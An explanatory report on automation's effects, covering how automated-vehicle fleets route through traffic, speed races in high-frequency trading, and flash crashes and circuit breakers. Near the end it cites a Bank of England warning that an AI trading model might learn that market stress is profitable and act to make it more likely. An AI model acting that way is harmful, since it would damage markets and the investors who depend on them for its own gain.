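The method can't expose a malicious operator that describes itself as selfish, because the city has to supply the objective. It also assumes a single fleet. Two-peaked travel times might be an easier warning sign, because road sensors could detect them without any information from the operator. They would justify an investigation but wouldn't be proof, since something else might be blocking the road on many days.

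### Counting the delay to others

A city could instead require automated vehicles to take account of the delay they cause. In their Ingolstadt simulation, Psarou and colleagues changed the score from which each vehicle learned its route. The score was

−(own travel time) − β × (delay to all other vehicles),

where β sets how much the delay counts. To measure the delay, the researchers ran each simulated day again without that vehicle and added up the change in everyone else's travel time. Economists call this the vehicle's marginal cost.

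With 40% of the vehicles automated, the changes from the time before automation were:

| β | Human drivers' trips | Automated vehicles' trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 1.7% longer | 3.7% shorter | 0.5% shorter |
| 0.1 | 1.1% longer | 3.8% shorter | 0.9% shorter |
| 0.2 | 1.0% longer | 2.5% shorter | 0.4% shorter |

A small weight removed about a third of the harm to human drivers without making the automated vehicles worse off. Doubling the weight barely helped the human drivers any more and left total traffic slightly worse than selfish routing did. This is surprising, because with β = 1 each vehicle's score would reflect its full effect on total travel time. The learning may be the problem, because the delay term adds up changes across about a thousand vehicles, many of which are also experimenting with routes, and this may obscure the effect of a vehicle's own choice.

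The method needs a lot of computing. Rerunning each day 414 times, leaving out a different automated vehicle each time, took about 4.1 million extra simulations. The researchers cut this to about 2.5 million by counting the delay only for the 40% of automated vehicles whose choices affected traffic most. This shortcut kept about two-thirds of the improvement for human drivers.

When they counted it for only the most influential 10%, those vehicles' trips were 0.2% longer than before automation, while the selfish vehicles' trips were 4.2% shorter. A customer who could choose would prefer the selfish car. An operator competing for customers is therefore unlikely to adopt this kind of routing by itself, at least for only some of its cars.

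### When altruistic routing backfires

Vehicles that try only to reduce total travel time can increase it if human drivers respond by changing their routes. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, work out when this happens. Their altruistic vehicles count everyone's time, including their own, unlike the altruistic fleet in the earlier simulation.

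They show that such vehicles never increase total travel time on networks where every trip passes through the same junctions in the same order and drivers choose only between parallel roads from one junction to the next. The vehicles have no effect if all routes take equally long when empty, because then they rank the routes just as human drivers do. On other networks, total travel time can rise.

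The example of Braess's paradox from the previous section shows how a fleet operator can gain by making independent driving worse. In it, 1,250 of 4,000 drivers use a motorway link to take two narrow streets instead of one, and every trip takes 71.25 minutes. Now suppose there is also a bypass that always takes 90 minutes, and that 100 of the cars are altruistic.

Those 100 cars take the bypass and lose 18.75 minutes each, or 1,875 in total. If no one else changed route, the other drivers would save 2,575 minutes between them, and total travel time would fall by 700 minutes. But the narrow streets are now quicker, so another 25 drivers switch to the link and use both streets. Once traffic settles, the other drivers save only about 1,463 minutes, and total travel time has risen by about 412 minutes.

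The human drivers still gain about 22 seconds each, so only people in the altruistic cars lose time. Yi and Wei calculated a similar case on a Braess network with an extra direct road. Total travel time rose until about 5% of the vehicles were altruistic, then fell. With a different travel time on the direct road, the total fell as the altruistic share grew, though it stayed the same over some ranges.

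Central control doesn't solve the problem in their model. If each extra car slows a road at least as much as the one before, an operator that routes all the altruistic vehicles together gets the same result as if each vehicle chose its own route.

### Tolls and route assignments

A toll can make selfish drivers take account of the delay they cause. If x cars use a road and each extra car adds t′(x) minutes to everyone's trip, the toll is worth x·t′(x) minutes. When every driver pays it and responds in the same way, traffic reaches the system optimum. Yi and Wei point out that this is no longer guaranteed when only some drivers respond. They also cite Brown and Marden's proof that any toll rule that ignores the network's layout and helps on some networks must do harm on others.

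A toll on all drivers could still make random jamming expensive for the operator. In the milder scenario above, the toll would be worth 9 minutes of travel time on the jammed road and 1 minute on the clear one. If drivers treat the toll as equal to that much travel time, a keen member's trip would be equivalent to 22.3 minutes in the fleet and 20 minutes driving independently. The operator would lose its keen members unless it paid part of their tolls. But the toll would have to change with each day's traffic, because a fixed charge would be the same on both roads.

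In *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) propose a refundable toll. A public planner assigns every vehicle a route, and each driver deposits tokens before setting off. Drivers who follow the route get their tokens back, and those who deviate lose some at the next junction and receive a new route. The planner can raise the penalty until enough drivers comply. Li and colleagues prefer tokens because ordinary road charges tend to favour richer drivers.

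This scheme puts the pressure on human drivers, whom the researchers treat as the main obstacle to efficient traffic. They suggest that people who keep running out of tokens might have to pay real money or lose access to some roads. The scheme would restrain a fleet operator only if it too had to follow the planner's routes.

Disclosure would be a more direct remedy for random jamming. If a city required the operator to publish its routing plan each morning, independent drivers could take the clear road, and the operator would lose the advantage that brings reluctant drivers into the fleet. The city would still have to check that the cars followed the plan.

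## What does machine speed cost slower traders, and what does it give them?

The fastest trading programs cost slower traders money mainly by widening the gap between the prices at which they can buy and sell. On the London Stock Exchange in 2015, races to trade at out-of-date prices cost other traders about 0.5 basis points (0.005%), or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Automation has also made trading cheaper, but most of that saving came before firms began competing over millionths of a second.

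### One race, step by step

A market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell the same share throughout the day. It earns the spread, the difference between its selling price and its lower buying price. Suppose one trades a fund in New York that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It offers to buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01. In Chicago, the price of a futures contract on the same index jumps, and the fund is now worth $100.10.

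Even at the speed of light, that news takes about 4 milliseconds to reach New York. The market maker and three equally fast rivals receive it at the same time. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer at $100.01, and each rival sends an order to buy at that price. The exchange handles the four messages one at a time, so the market maker has a one-in-four chance of being first. Otherwise, a rival buys shares worth $100.10 for $100.01, and the market maker loses 9 cents per share.

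With N equally fast firms, the market maker loses the race with probability (N − 1)/N. Matching its rivals' speed therefore gives it little protection if there are many of them.

A person can lose in the same way by not cancelling an order on the exchange in time. Someone who buys at the market maker's price takes no part in the race, but pays a spread that has to cover the market maker's losses.

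### How investors pay for the races

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, work out how wide the spread has to be. In their model, investors arrive at random to buy or sell one share, and each pays the market maker half the spread, s/2. The share's value also jumps at random by an amount J, and every trading firm sees the jump at once. A firm that trades at the old price gains J − s/2. Competition between firms brings the spread to the level where

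investor trades per hour × s/2 = jumps per hour × (J − s/2).

Suppose there are 60 investor trades an hour and 6 price jumps of 3 cents each. Then the spread s satisfies 60 × s/2 = 6 × (3 − s/2), which makes it about 0.55 cents. Investors pay this spread even though nobody has private information. In the classic models of trading, market makers need a spread because some customers know something they don't.

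The right-hand side counts every jump, even though the market maker sometimes cancels in time. To see why, suppose four equally fast firms compete and one makes the market. Investors pay it 16.4 cents an hour. It loses three-quarters of the races, which costs it 12.3 cents and leaves it 4.1. Each of the other three wins a quarter of the races and also earns 4.1 cents. If the spread were narrower, the market maker would earn more by giving up its role and racing to take another firm's offers.

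If each of the four firms spends 4.1 cents an hour on fast computers and connections, together they spend the whole 16.4 cents that investors pay, and none makes a profit.

The equation has no term for the firms' speed. If all four doubled their speed, investors would pay the same spread, but any firm that fell behind would stop winning races. In 2010 Spread Networks spent $300 million on a straighter cable between New York and Chicago, which saved traders 3 milliseconds.

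Competition on speed did little to reduce the profit available from trading between Chicago futures and the New York fund. Budish, Cramton and Shim searched price records from 2005 to 2011 for moments when one price had moved and the other had not, and found about 900 a day. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit per contract hardly changed, apart from a rise during the 2008 financial crisis. The number of opportunities mostly depended on how much prices moved. The researchers estimate that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year across all exchanges.

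### Counting races in London

Ordinary exchange records leave out the firms that arrived too late, so they can't show a race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message between the London Stock Exchange and its users over 43 trading days, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data included about 2.2 billion messages for the 350 largest British listed companies.

The study counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade the same share at the same price, or cancel an order at that price, at nearly the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The time allowed between messages averaged about 200 millionths of a second and never exceeded 500 millionths. If messages arrived at random, two would fall that close together only once or twice a day for a typical large company's share. The actual figure was 537 a day, or about one a minute.

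These races took up 0.043 seconds a day for each stock but accounted for 22% of the value traded. The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money a second later. The finishes were so close that, about 4% of the time, small random delays inside the exchange's computers changed the order, and the winning message was one that had arrived slightly after a losing one.

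Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of the value of all trades, or 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside races. Traders outside the races paid a little over 3 basis points to the firms whose offers they accepted. Dividing 0.53 by that figure gives the study's estimate that trading would be 17% cheaper without races.

Without races, most of the spread would remain, because market makers also lose money to customers with private information. Suppose five of the six hourly jumps in the example above reflect private information and one reflects public information. The market maker would still have to cover losses from the five private jumps, so the spread would fall from 0.55 cents to 0.46, or by about 15%.

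The estimate for London depends heavily on how close together two messages have to be to count as a race.

| Longest time between messages | Races a day for each large company | Cost, as a share of all trading | Estimated saving without races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 millionths of a second | 389 | 0.26 basis points | 9.5% |
| Main method (about 200 on average) | 537 | 0.42 basis points | 17% |
| 500 millionths of a second | 720 | 0.60 basis points | 28% |
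| 1 thousandth of a second | 768 | 0.68 basis points | 35% |
| 3 thousandths of a second | 800 | 0.74 basis points | 42% |

A longer window includes races that slower firms also tried to win, but also some cases where the winner simply understood the news sooner. Whatever the window, the saving is calculated from the model of Budish, Cramton and Shim, because nobody has stopped the races in London and measured the result.

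Aquilina and colleagues say that the cost is small enough for ordinary households saving for retirement to ignore. It matters more to large investors. Extrapolating from London data, they estimate that speed races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 to $8.4 billion.

### Who loses the races

Six firms won 82% of the races in London and made more than 80% of the losing attempts. They made about 80% of the purchases and sales at out-of-date prices but had posted only 42% of the offers taken in those trades; other participants had posted the rest. Four of the six specialised in taking other people's offers, and their trades against participants outside the six made up about a third of all the value traded in races.

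Market makers lost money in races whether they were fast or slow. When others took their offers in a race, the six fastest firms had lost 1.7 basis points ten seconds later, and everyone else had lost 1.9. On their other trades, the fastest firms made 0.35 basis points and the rest made 0.15.

The difference is surprisingly small, given that the fast firms tried to cancel in 35% of the races involving their offers and the others in only 8%. But the average leaves out the trades that firms avoid by canceling in time. Speed also costs money. In the four-firm example, a slow market maker that lost all six races would pay out 16.4 cents an hour, the same amount it receives from investors, and would break even because it spends nothing on speed. Aquilina and colleagues extend the model in this way to explain why slower firms still post so many offers.

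The records identify firms, so they don't show how much of the loss fell on individual investors, whose orders reach the exchange through brokers.

### What automation has given investors

Over the longer term, electronic trading has made it cheaper to buy and sell shares. Aquilina and colleagues accept this, and cite research showing that most of the fall in costs happened between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Computers replaced people on trading floors in those years, well before traders competed over millionths of a second. The timing suggests that investors gained more from automation than from later increases in speed.

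In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began publishing its best prices automatically, which staff had previously done by hand, so trading programs could respond sooner. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used this change to test the effects of automation. It found that spreads narrowed, especially for large companies, and that quoted prices reflected new information better. Market makers kept part of the gain for a time, because their revenue per trade rose while their losses to better-informed traders fell.

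Even recent increases in speed have sometimes helped investors. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) cites two examples. The spread that investors actually paid fell by 2% when the Swedish exchange let market makers pay for faster connections, and by 10% after the Japanese exchange upgraded its system to respond faster.

Speed can lower a market maker's costs by letting it cancel old offers sooner and quickly resell shares it doesn't want to hold. In Budish, Cramton and Shim's model, canceling sooner doesn't benefit investors if everyone else is just as fast. The model leaves out the benefit of faster resale, because firms in it can always resell shares at their current value at no cost. It may therefore understate what investors gain from fast market makers.

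Faster trading also speeds up price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect new information. In 2011, the New York fund's price began to catch up with Chicago's about 90 milliseconds sooner than it had in 2005. This helps anyone who trades within those 90 milliseconds, but makes almost no difference to someone who will hold the fund for years or to a company deciding whether to raise money for a factory.

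### What happened when it rained

Researchers used interruptions from bad weather to test what the fastest firms' advantage costs other traders. In 2011 and 2012, trading firms could send news between Chicago and New York by fibre-optic cable or by microwave, which was about 30% faster. Only a small group of firms had access to the microwave networks. When heavy rain or snow interrupted the signal, those firms had to use the cable like everyone else.

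*Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) found that when rain disrupted the microwave networks between Chicago and New York, market makers lost less to better-informed traders and trading costs fell. Indriawan and colleagues report that the spread investors paid fell by 2.6%. The rain is unlikely to affect investors' costs except through the networks, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of fast and slow markets.

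Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for high-frequency traders, drew a different lesson from an earlier version of the study. He accepted that some measures of market quality got worse when only a few firms had microwave links, but pointed out that those measures recovered once access became widespread. He concluded that fast technology helps investors when enough firms have it.

Both accounts fit the data, but they disagree about whether equal speed is enough. Wider access removes the speed difference, as the rain did, but in the model of Budish, Cramton and Shim equally fast firms keep racing and investors keep paying. The London data support the model on this point, since races made up a fifth of trading even though the leading firms were almost equally fast.

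The 2.6% from the rain study is much smaller than the 17% from London, but the figures measure different things. The rain removed one group's lead on one route, while firms could still race one another over the cable. The 17% is an estimate of the effect of ending all the races.

### People against programs in the laboratory

In a real market, researchers can't easily measure how much a person loses to a program, because they don't know what each trader was willing to pay. In a laboratory, they can set that amount in advance. They might tell one participant that a unit is worth $1.20 to her. If she buys it for $1.00, she makes 20 cents.

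Das and colleagues at IBM used this method in 2001 for what they described as the first experiments in which people and programs traded in the same continuous market (*Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*). The programs consistently made more than the people. The researchers hadn't expected this, because in earlier experiments both all-human and all-program markets had captured nearly all the available gains. Prices in the mixed market also stayed away from the level where supply equals demand, though they had settled there in the earlier markets.

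Traders had no outside news to react to, so latency arbitrage can't explain the programs' advantage. But a program can accept a generous offer before a person has finished reading it, and it doesn't mistype prices. The available gains were fixed, so any extra the programs captured left less for the people.

In later experiments, Cartlidge and colleagues varied the programs' speed. *Too Fast Too Furious*, their 2012 paper, reports that faster trading agents "can give less efficient markets".

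These experiments probably exaggerate an ordinary investor's disadvantage today. Participants had to trade by hand against the programs, whereas someone who buys shares through a broker can usually leave the details of the trade to the broker's software. The experiments are a better guide for people who trade by hand many times a day.

### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose to end the races by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short time, for example 100 milliseconds, then match them all at a single price, regardless of when each arrived within that time.

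Suppose buyers want 20 shares at $10.00 and 50 at $9.99, while sellers offer 50 at $10.00 and 50 at $10.01. The exchange matches 20 shares at $10.00. The other orders can wait for the next auction.

This protects a market maker in two ways. First, it usually has time to cancel. If it learns the news 10 millionths of a second after its rivals, they can buy at its old price only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, the chance of that is one in 10,000. Second, rivals who want the same shares have to outbid one another. In the earlier example, the fund was worth $100.10 and the old offer was $100.01. Competing bids would push the price up towards $100.10, so the market maker would lose little even if it failed to cancel. The Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks, says the expected benefit to investors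 is lower trading costs, since they ultimately pay for the race.

Critics argue that the auctions create new problems. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) points out that traders can't know whether an order will go through until the auction ends. An exchange also needs a new way to divide the shares when traders want more than are available at the same price. If it fills the same fraction of every order, someone who wants 100 shares and expects to get half has a reason to ask for 200. Both problems are real, although Citadel Securities is a large market maker with a financial interest in the outcome.

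With auctions every 100 milliseconds, an order would wait 50 milliseconds on average, which would hardly trouble a person. The delay could be a greater problem for a market maker that wants to sell in one market what it has just bought in another. Private information also complicates the theory, because batch auctions may then let even competing market makers charge more than their costs.

### Taiwan's move to continuous trading

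When the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020, it was the only large exchange still trading mainly in batches, with an auction about every five seconds. According to the Taipei Times (2020), the exchange expected continuous trading to be more efficient and to give investors more information before they traded. A manager at one securities firm worried about introducing a new system while the market was so volatile, because the COVID-19 pandemic had just caused share prices to collapse.

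The pandemic also makes the effect of the switch hard to measure, so researchers compared Taiwan with other Asian markets that had not changed their rules, but reached opposite conclusions.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison market | South Korea | Hong Kong |
| Taiwanese shares | The 100 largest companies | All listed companies |
| Main period | Three months before and three months after, leaving out February to April 2020 | One year before and one year after |
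| Spread | 5.1% wider, or about 1.1 basis points | 0.08 to 0.2 basis points narrower |
| Shares on offer | 3.4% fewer at the best prices (a statistically weak result) | More than twice as many across the five best prices |
| Amount traded | Higher | Higher |

Indriawan and colleagues found that the part of the spread that covers market makers' losses to better-informed or faster traders grew by 36%, as the theory of Budish, Cramton and Shim predicts. The rest, which covers market makers' other costs and profits, shrank by 11%, perhaps because they could adjust their holdings at any moment and spread their fixed costs over more trades. The two effects cancelled out in rarely traded shares, but investors paid more in frequently traded ones. Prices became more efficient by some measures and less by others.

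The two studies' results for the spread deserve different weight. Indriawan and colleagues calculated it from orders and trades, and matched each Taiwanese company with a similar Korean one. Citadel Securities used price movements over two minutes as a stand-in for the spread. Its headline fall of 18% in volatility is also less impressive than it sounds. Volatility in Taiwan fell by 5.5%, and the rest of the figure comes from a rise of 12.5% in Hong Kong. (Indriawan and colleagues also had to use a stand-in before the switch, because an auction has no quoted spread. They took the best prices of the orders left unfilled.)

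Citadel Securities' evidence on the number of shares on offer is harder to dismiss. The number more than doubled in Taiwan and hardly changed in Hong Kong. For the 30 most traded shares, it rose four- or fivefold. Indriawan and colleagues counted only the orders at the best prices, so both results could be right: a small order might have become slightly more expensive while a large one became easier to fill. But in continuous trading, programs can withdraw their offers while a large order is still going through, so the number displayed may overstate how many shares an investor can buy.

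Taiwan is also an imperfect test of the auctions that Budish, Cramton and Shim propose. Its five-second interval was 50 times as long as their example of 100 milliseconds, and the exchange introduced new types of order at the same time as continuous trading. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the Taiwanese market worked better overall as the exchange cut the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. Together with the results of Indriawan and colleagues, this suggests that an interval can be too long as well as too short, though Taiwan never tried one below a second.

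### Slowing everyone down, or only some

A speed bump is a small delay that an exchange adds to the messages it receives. A symmetric speed bump delays every message by the same amount, so by itself it does not stop a race. In the example at the start of this section, the market maker's cancellation and its rivals' orders would all arrive later but in the same order.

A symmetric bump can work when the exchange exempts its own computers from the delay. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. Some orders already waiting on IEX follow the best price on other exchanges, and IEX updates those without the delay. If a trading firm sees a price change elsewhere, its order therefore reaches IEX too late to trade with them at the old price. Ordinary orders with a fixed price don't get this protection.

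An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that would trade at once but lets cancellations through immediately. With a delay of 3 milliseconds, a market maker could be almost 3 milliseconds slower than its rivals and still withdraw its offer in time. In London, Aquilina and colleagues found that firms outside the top six made most of their cancellation attempts within 3 milliseconds of the start of a race, so a delay of that length could have let many of those attempts succeed. It would also reduce the reward for being a few millionths of a second faster.

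But the delay also applies to investors. Suppose a pension fund buys shares on several exchanges at once. A market maker that sees the first purchase could use the 3 milliseconds to withdraw its offers elsewhere, even though no news has changed the shares' value. The displayed price would then be less reliable for the investors the bump is meant to help. Batch auctions don't give market makers this extra time to react to an order that is already on its way.

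American regulators have treated the two kinds of bump differently. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, approved IEX as an exchange in 2016 but rejected an asymmetric delay that Cboe, another exchange operator, proposed in 2019. The derivatives regulator let a futures exchange introduce an asymmetric delay for gold and silver contracts. In 2021, Aquilina and colleagues saw no broad agreement among the world's regulators about what rules, if any, were appropriate.

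### Why exchanges have little reason to change

Exchanges earn money from the race by selling fast data feeds and space for trading firms' computers next to their own. Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) model competition between American exchanges and find that a better market design would bring large benefits to society but much smaller ones to the exchange that adopted it. An established exchange that sells speed might lose money by adopting it.

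Trading fees push in the same direction, because the races generate trades. In Taiwan, the amount traded rose after the switch, even though Indriawan and colleagues found that investors' costs rose too. An exchange that judged the switch by its own income would have considered it a success.

In 2021 the SEC approved Cboe's plan to hold periodic auctions alongside continuous trading on BYX, one of its smaller exchanges. Investors who prefer an auction can then choose one, but offers in the continuous market remain exposed to the same speed races as before.

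## What happens when trading programs react before people can step in?

When a price falls quickly, many trading programs protect their owners by selling or withdrawing offers to buy, and together they can leave a market with almost no buyers. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the main American stock-index future lost 5.1% in 13 minutes. Trading then halted automatically for five seconds, and the price recovered over the next 23 minutes. Automatic halts and limits can help because people may react within a second but need much longer to work out what has gone wrong. But the evidence for halts comes from only a few cases, and a badly designed halt may encourage people to sell sooner.

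### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Each contract was worth about $50,000. The official account is a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds an analysis of E-mini trades on that day and the three days before.

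At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when prices were already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders and longer-term investors bought some of the contracts. Other firms bought E-minis and sold shares or funds that track the same index, which spread the selling to the stock market.

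High-frequency traders rarely hold a large position for long. After buying about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes, some of them began to sell, often to one another. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010, draft revised 2014) found that these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, about half of all trading, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200 contracts.

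This trading could also speed up the fund's program, which sold in proportion to volume. Contracts that pass from one fast trader to another add to volume without adding a lasting buyer. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day, so the 9% rule let the program sell nearly eight times as fast.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers were then offering to take fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price had just fallen 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts, according to Senate testimony by CME's chairman (Duffy, 2010).

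CME's software then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and CME restarted the market with an auction. The price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the fall.

Many individual shares fell for longer. Small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if a price drops to a set level. These orders now reached exchanges with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. The fall in share prices briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

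### What each account blames

In their official report, the regulators blame the large sell order in a thin market, and then a shortage of buyers, first of the E-mini and later of individual shares. Kirilenko and colleagues broadly agree in their paper, but the two accounts are not independent, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of that paper.

As prices fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, which was more than fast traders could absorb, according to the published paper. The 16 accounts it classifies as high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Other traders bought most of the excess, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time.

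Kirilenko and colleagues also found that fast traders responded to price changes during the fall much as they had on the previous three days. On those earlier days, they made 34% of all sales that accepted the best offer to buy, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold this way before a price drop. In the 2014 draft, the researchers argue that this habit does little harm in a calm market but deepens a fall when buyers are scarce, and conclude that fast traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. They couldn't measure how much the habit cost slower market makers, because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data.

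Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. Normally, if a contract becomes cheap in one market, arbitrageurs buy it there and sell its equivalent in another. Their paper *The Flash Crash* presents suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down, which left the fund to find buyers in a single market. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the shares whose prices first differed between exchanges were also the first to crash.

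Eric Hunsader, who ran the market-data firm Nanex, rejected the official explanation. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, he blames a trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds. Nanex also argued that the fund never used orders that would trade immediately. That argument looks weak, because Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

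These accounts disagree more about what started the fall than what deepened it. A sudden sale of 3,000 contracts could have caused a sharp drop at the end even if the fund's selling had already used up most of the buyers.

### How sensible rules combine into a crash

Suppose ten trading firms each let their program hold up to 300 contracts, and an investor starts selling 1,000 a minute. The programs buy everything for three minutes and the price barely moves, but by the fourth minute they have all reached their limits.

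Each program now has to sell before it can buy again, but the only quick buyers are the other nine, which are also at their limits. The programs pass the same contracts among themselves, and the price falls until an outsider is willing to buy. If a few firms have also set their programs to withdraw when prices become volatile, the price falls even faster.

Every rule in this example protects the firm that uses it. A firm that removed its limit might lose heavily while the others escaped, so no firm has a good reason to change its rule alone. The problem is also hard to spot, because heavy trading can look like strong demand.

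People can still step in before the last moments of such a crash. The mutual fund group had 13 minutes to stop its program, and a minimum price would have stopped it automatically, but no one could have judged the final half-second fall in time.

### Knight Capital and 45 minutes of unwanted trades

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its staff could not stop a faulty program quickly enough. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

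Knight had installed new code in the system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician forgot to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still had code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the signal for the new feature switched the old code on. The old code used to stop sending orders when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had since moved the part that counted completed trades and never retested the rest.

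The server therefore kept trading after customers had received all their shares. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight did more than half the trading in 37 companies' shares while their prices moved by over 10%.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code, but these were not designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders.

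The engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so further orders activated the old code there too.

Knight's staff had far more time than a person needs to react, but the program kept trading while they looked for the cause. They had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the losses before anyone found the cause. The episode pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC (2013) announced that the fine was its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

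### Price jumps shorter than a human response

Much smaller crashes and spikes happen regularly. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, found 18,520 of them in American share prices between 2006 and 2011, or more than ten per trading day. They counted a crash or spike when a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. Some lasted only 25 milliseconds.

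A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues found that the pattern of market events changes at about this time scale. The sizes of events longer than a second fit a power law, a statistical pattern common in financial markets, but the fit fails when shorter events are included. They suggest that people influence prices on longer time scales, but only machines do on shorter ones.

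But a brief price jump can begin with a slow human decision. Suppose someone orders 5,000 shares at any price, and sellers offer only 300 at each price, starting at $15.00 and rising a cent at a time. The exchange fills the order at 17 successive prices within milliseconds. The price rises 16 times in a row, by about 1.1% in total, which meets the definition even if the buyer took hours to decide.

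Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) give evidence in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* that this pattern is common. They cite an earlier study in which single large orders triggered 60% of the events in 2007 and 2008. Using almost the same definition as Johnson and colleagues, they found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded American shares. However, 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on one day, when traders who had bet against the company rushed to buy its shares back.

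The spread tended to widen before an event began. Most events came after the market's main session opened or after it closed, when fewer orders are usually waiting. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that a temporary shortage of orders is probably the main cause, and that either people or programs can create one by cancelling orders. They couldn't rule out programs reacting to one another, because they didn't have complete records of waiting orders.

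The events show that a price can jump and sometimes recover before a person can respond, but they are weak evidence that machines set off most of the jumps by reacting to one another.

### Halts and price bands

A circuit breaker stops trading after a large price move. This gives people time to check the news, look for errors and decide whether to buy. CME's five-second halt was too short for much of that, but it interrupted the selling and let buyers' orders collect before the restart.

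The recovery in 2010 is the best-known evidence for halts, and the 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues recommends using short ones more often. But a single recovery can't prove that the halt caused it, since the low price might have attracted buyers anyway. CME used several 10-second pauses in stock-index futures one evening in December 2018 and said they prevented a steeper fall, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). That claim is equally hard to test. A drawback of the pauses was that CME rejected orders to trade immediately, including parts of larger orders that programs were carrying out.

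Halting trading on only one exchange can fail. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several shares, but brokers' systems sent orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent at 2:47:54, when the E-mini was already recovering. CME Group (2010) used this case to criticise uncoordinated rules and urged regulators to require uniform price limits and short pauses everywhere. CME had an interest in praising its own system, but the one-cent trades support its argument.

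A price band blocks trades too far from a recent price while letting others continue. With a band of 5%, a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42, so no one can accidentally sell it for a cent. But a band also delays trading at the right price when bad news has made the share worth $30. American exchanges introduced bands for individual shares after the flash crash.

Price bands don't catch every error. Knight had a limit that blocked orders priced more than 9.5% from the best price on the market, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had, a faulty program could have kept trading at prices inside the limit.

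A halt can also cause the selling it is meant to stop. If trading will end for the day after a 7% fall, an investor who might need cash has a reason to sell when the market is down 5 or 6%. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first trading day and again on the fourth, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The regulator then suspended the rule. Share prices had other reasons to fall that week, so the episode suggests a magnet effect but doesn't prove one. A five-second halt gives investors much less reason to sell early.

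### Programs that act alike

In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned that if many trading firms use the same AI models and data, their trades could become more similar and worsen a crisis. The Bank of England raised the same concern in April 2025. It added that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

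These are warnings about what could happen, not findings about a crash that AI has caused. The programs in the 2010 crash didn't need to learn anything to do damage. The fund's program followed a fixed rule about volume.

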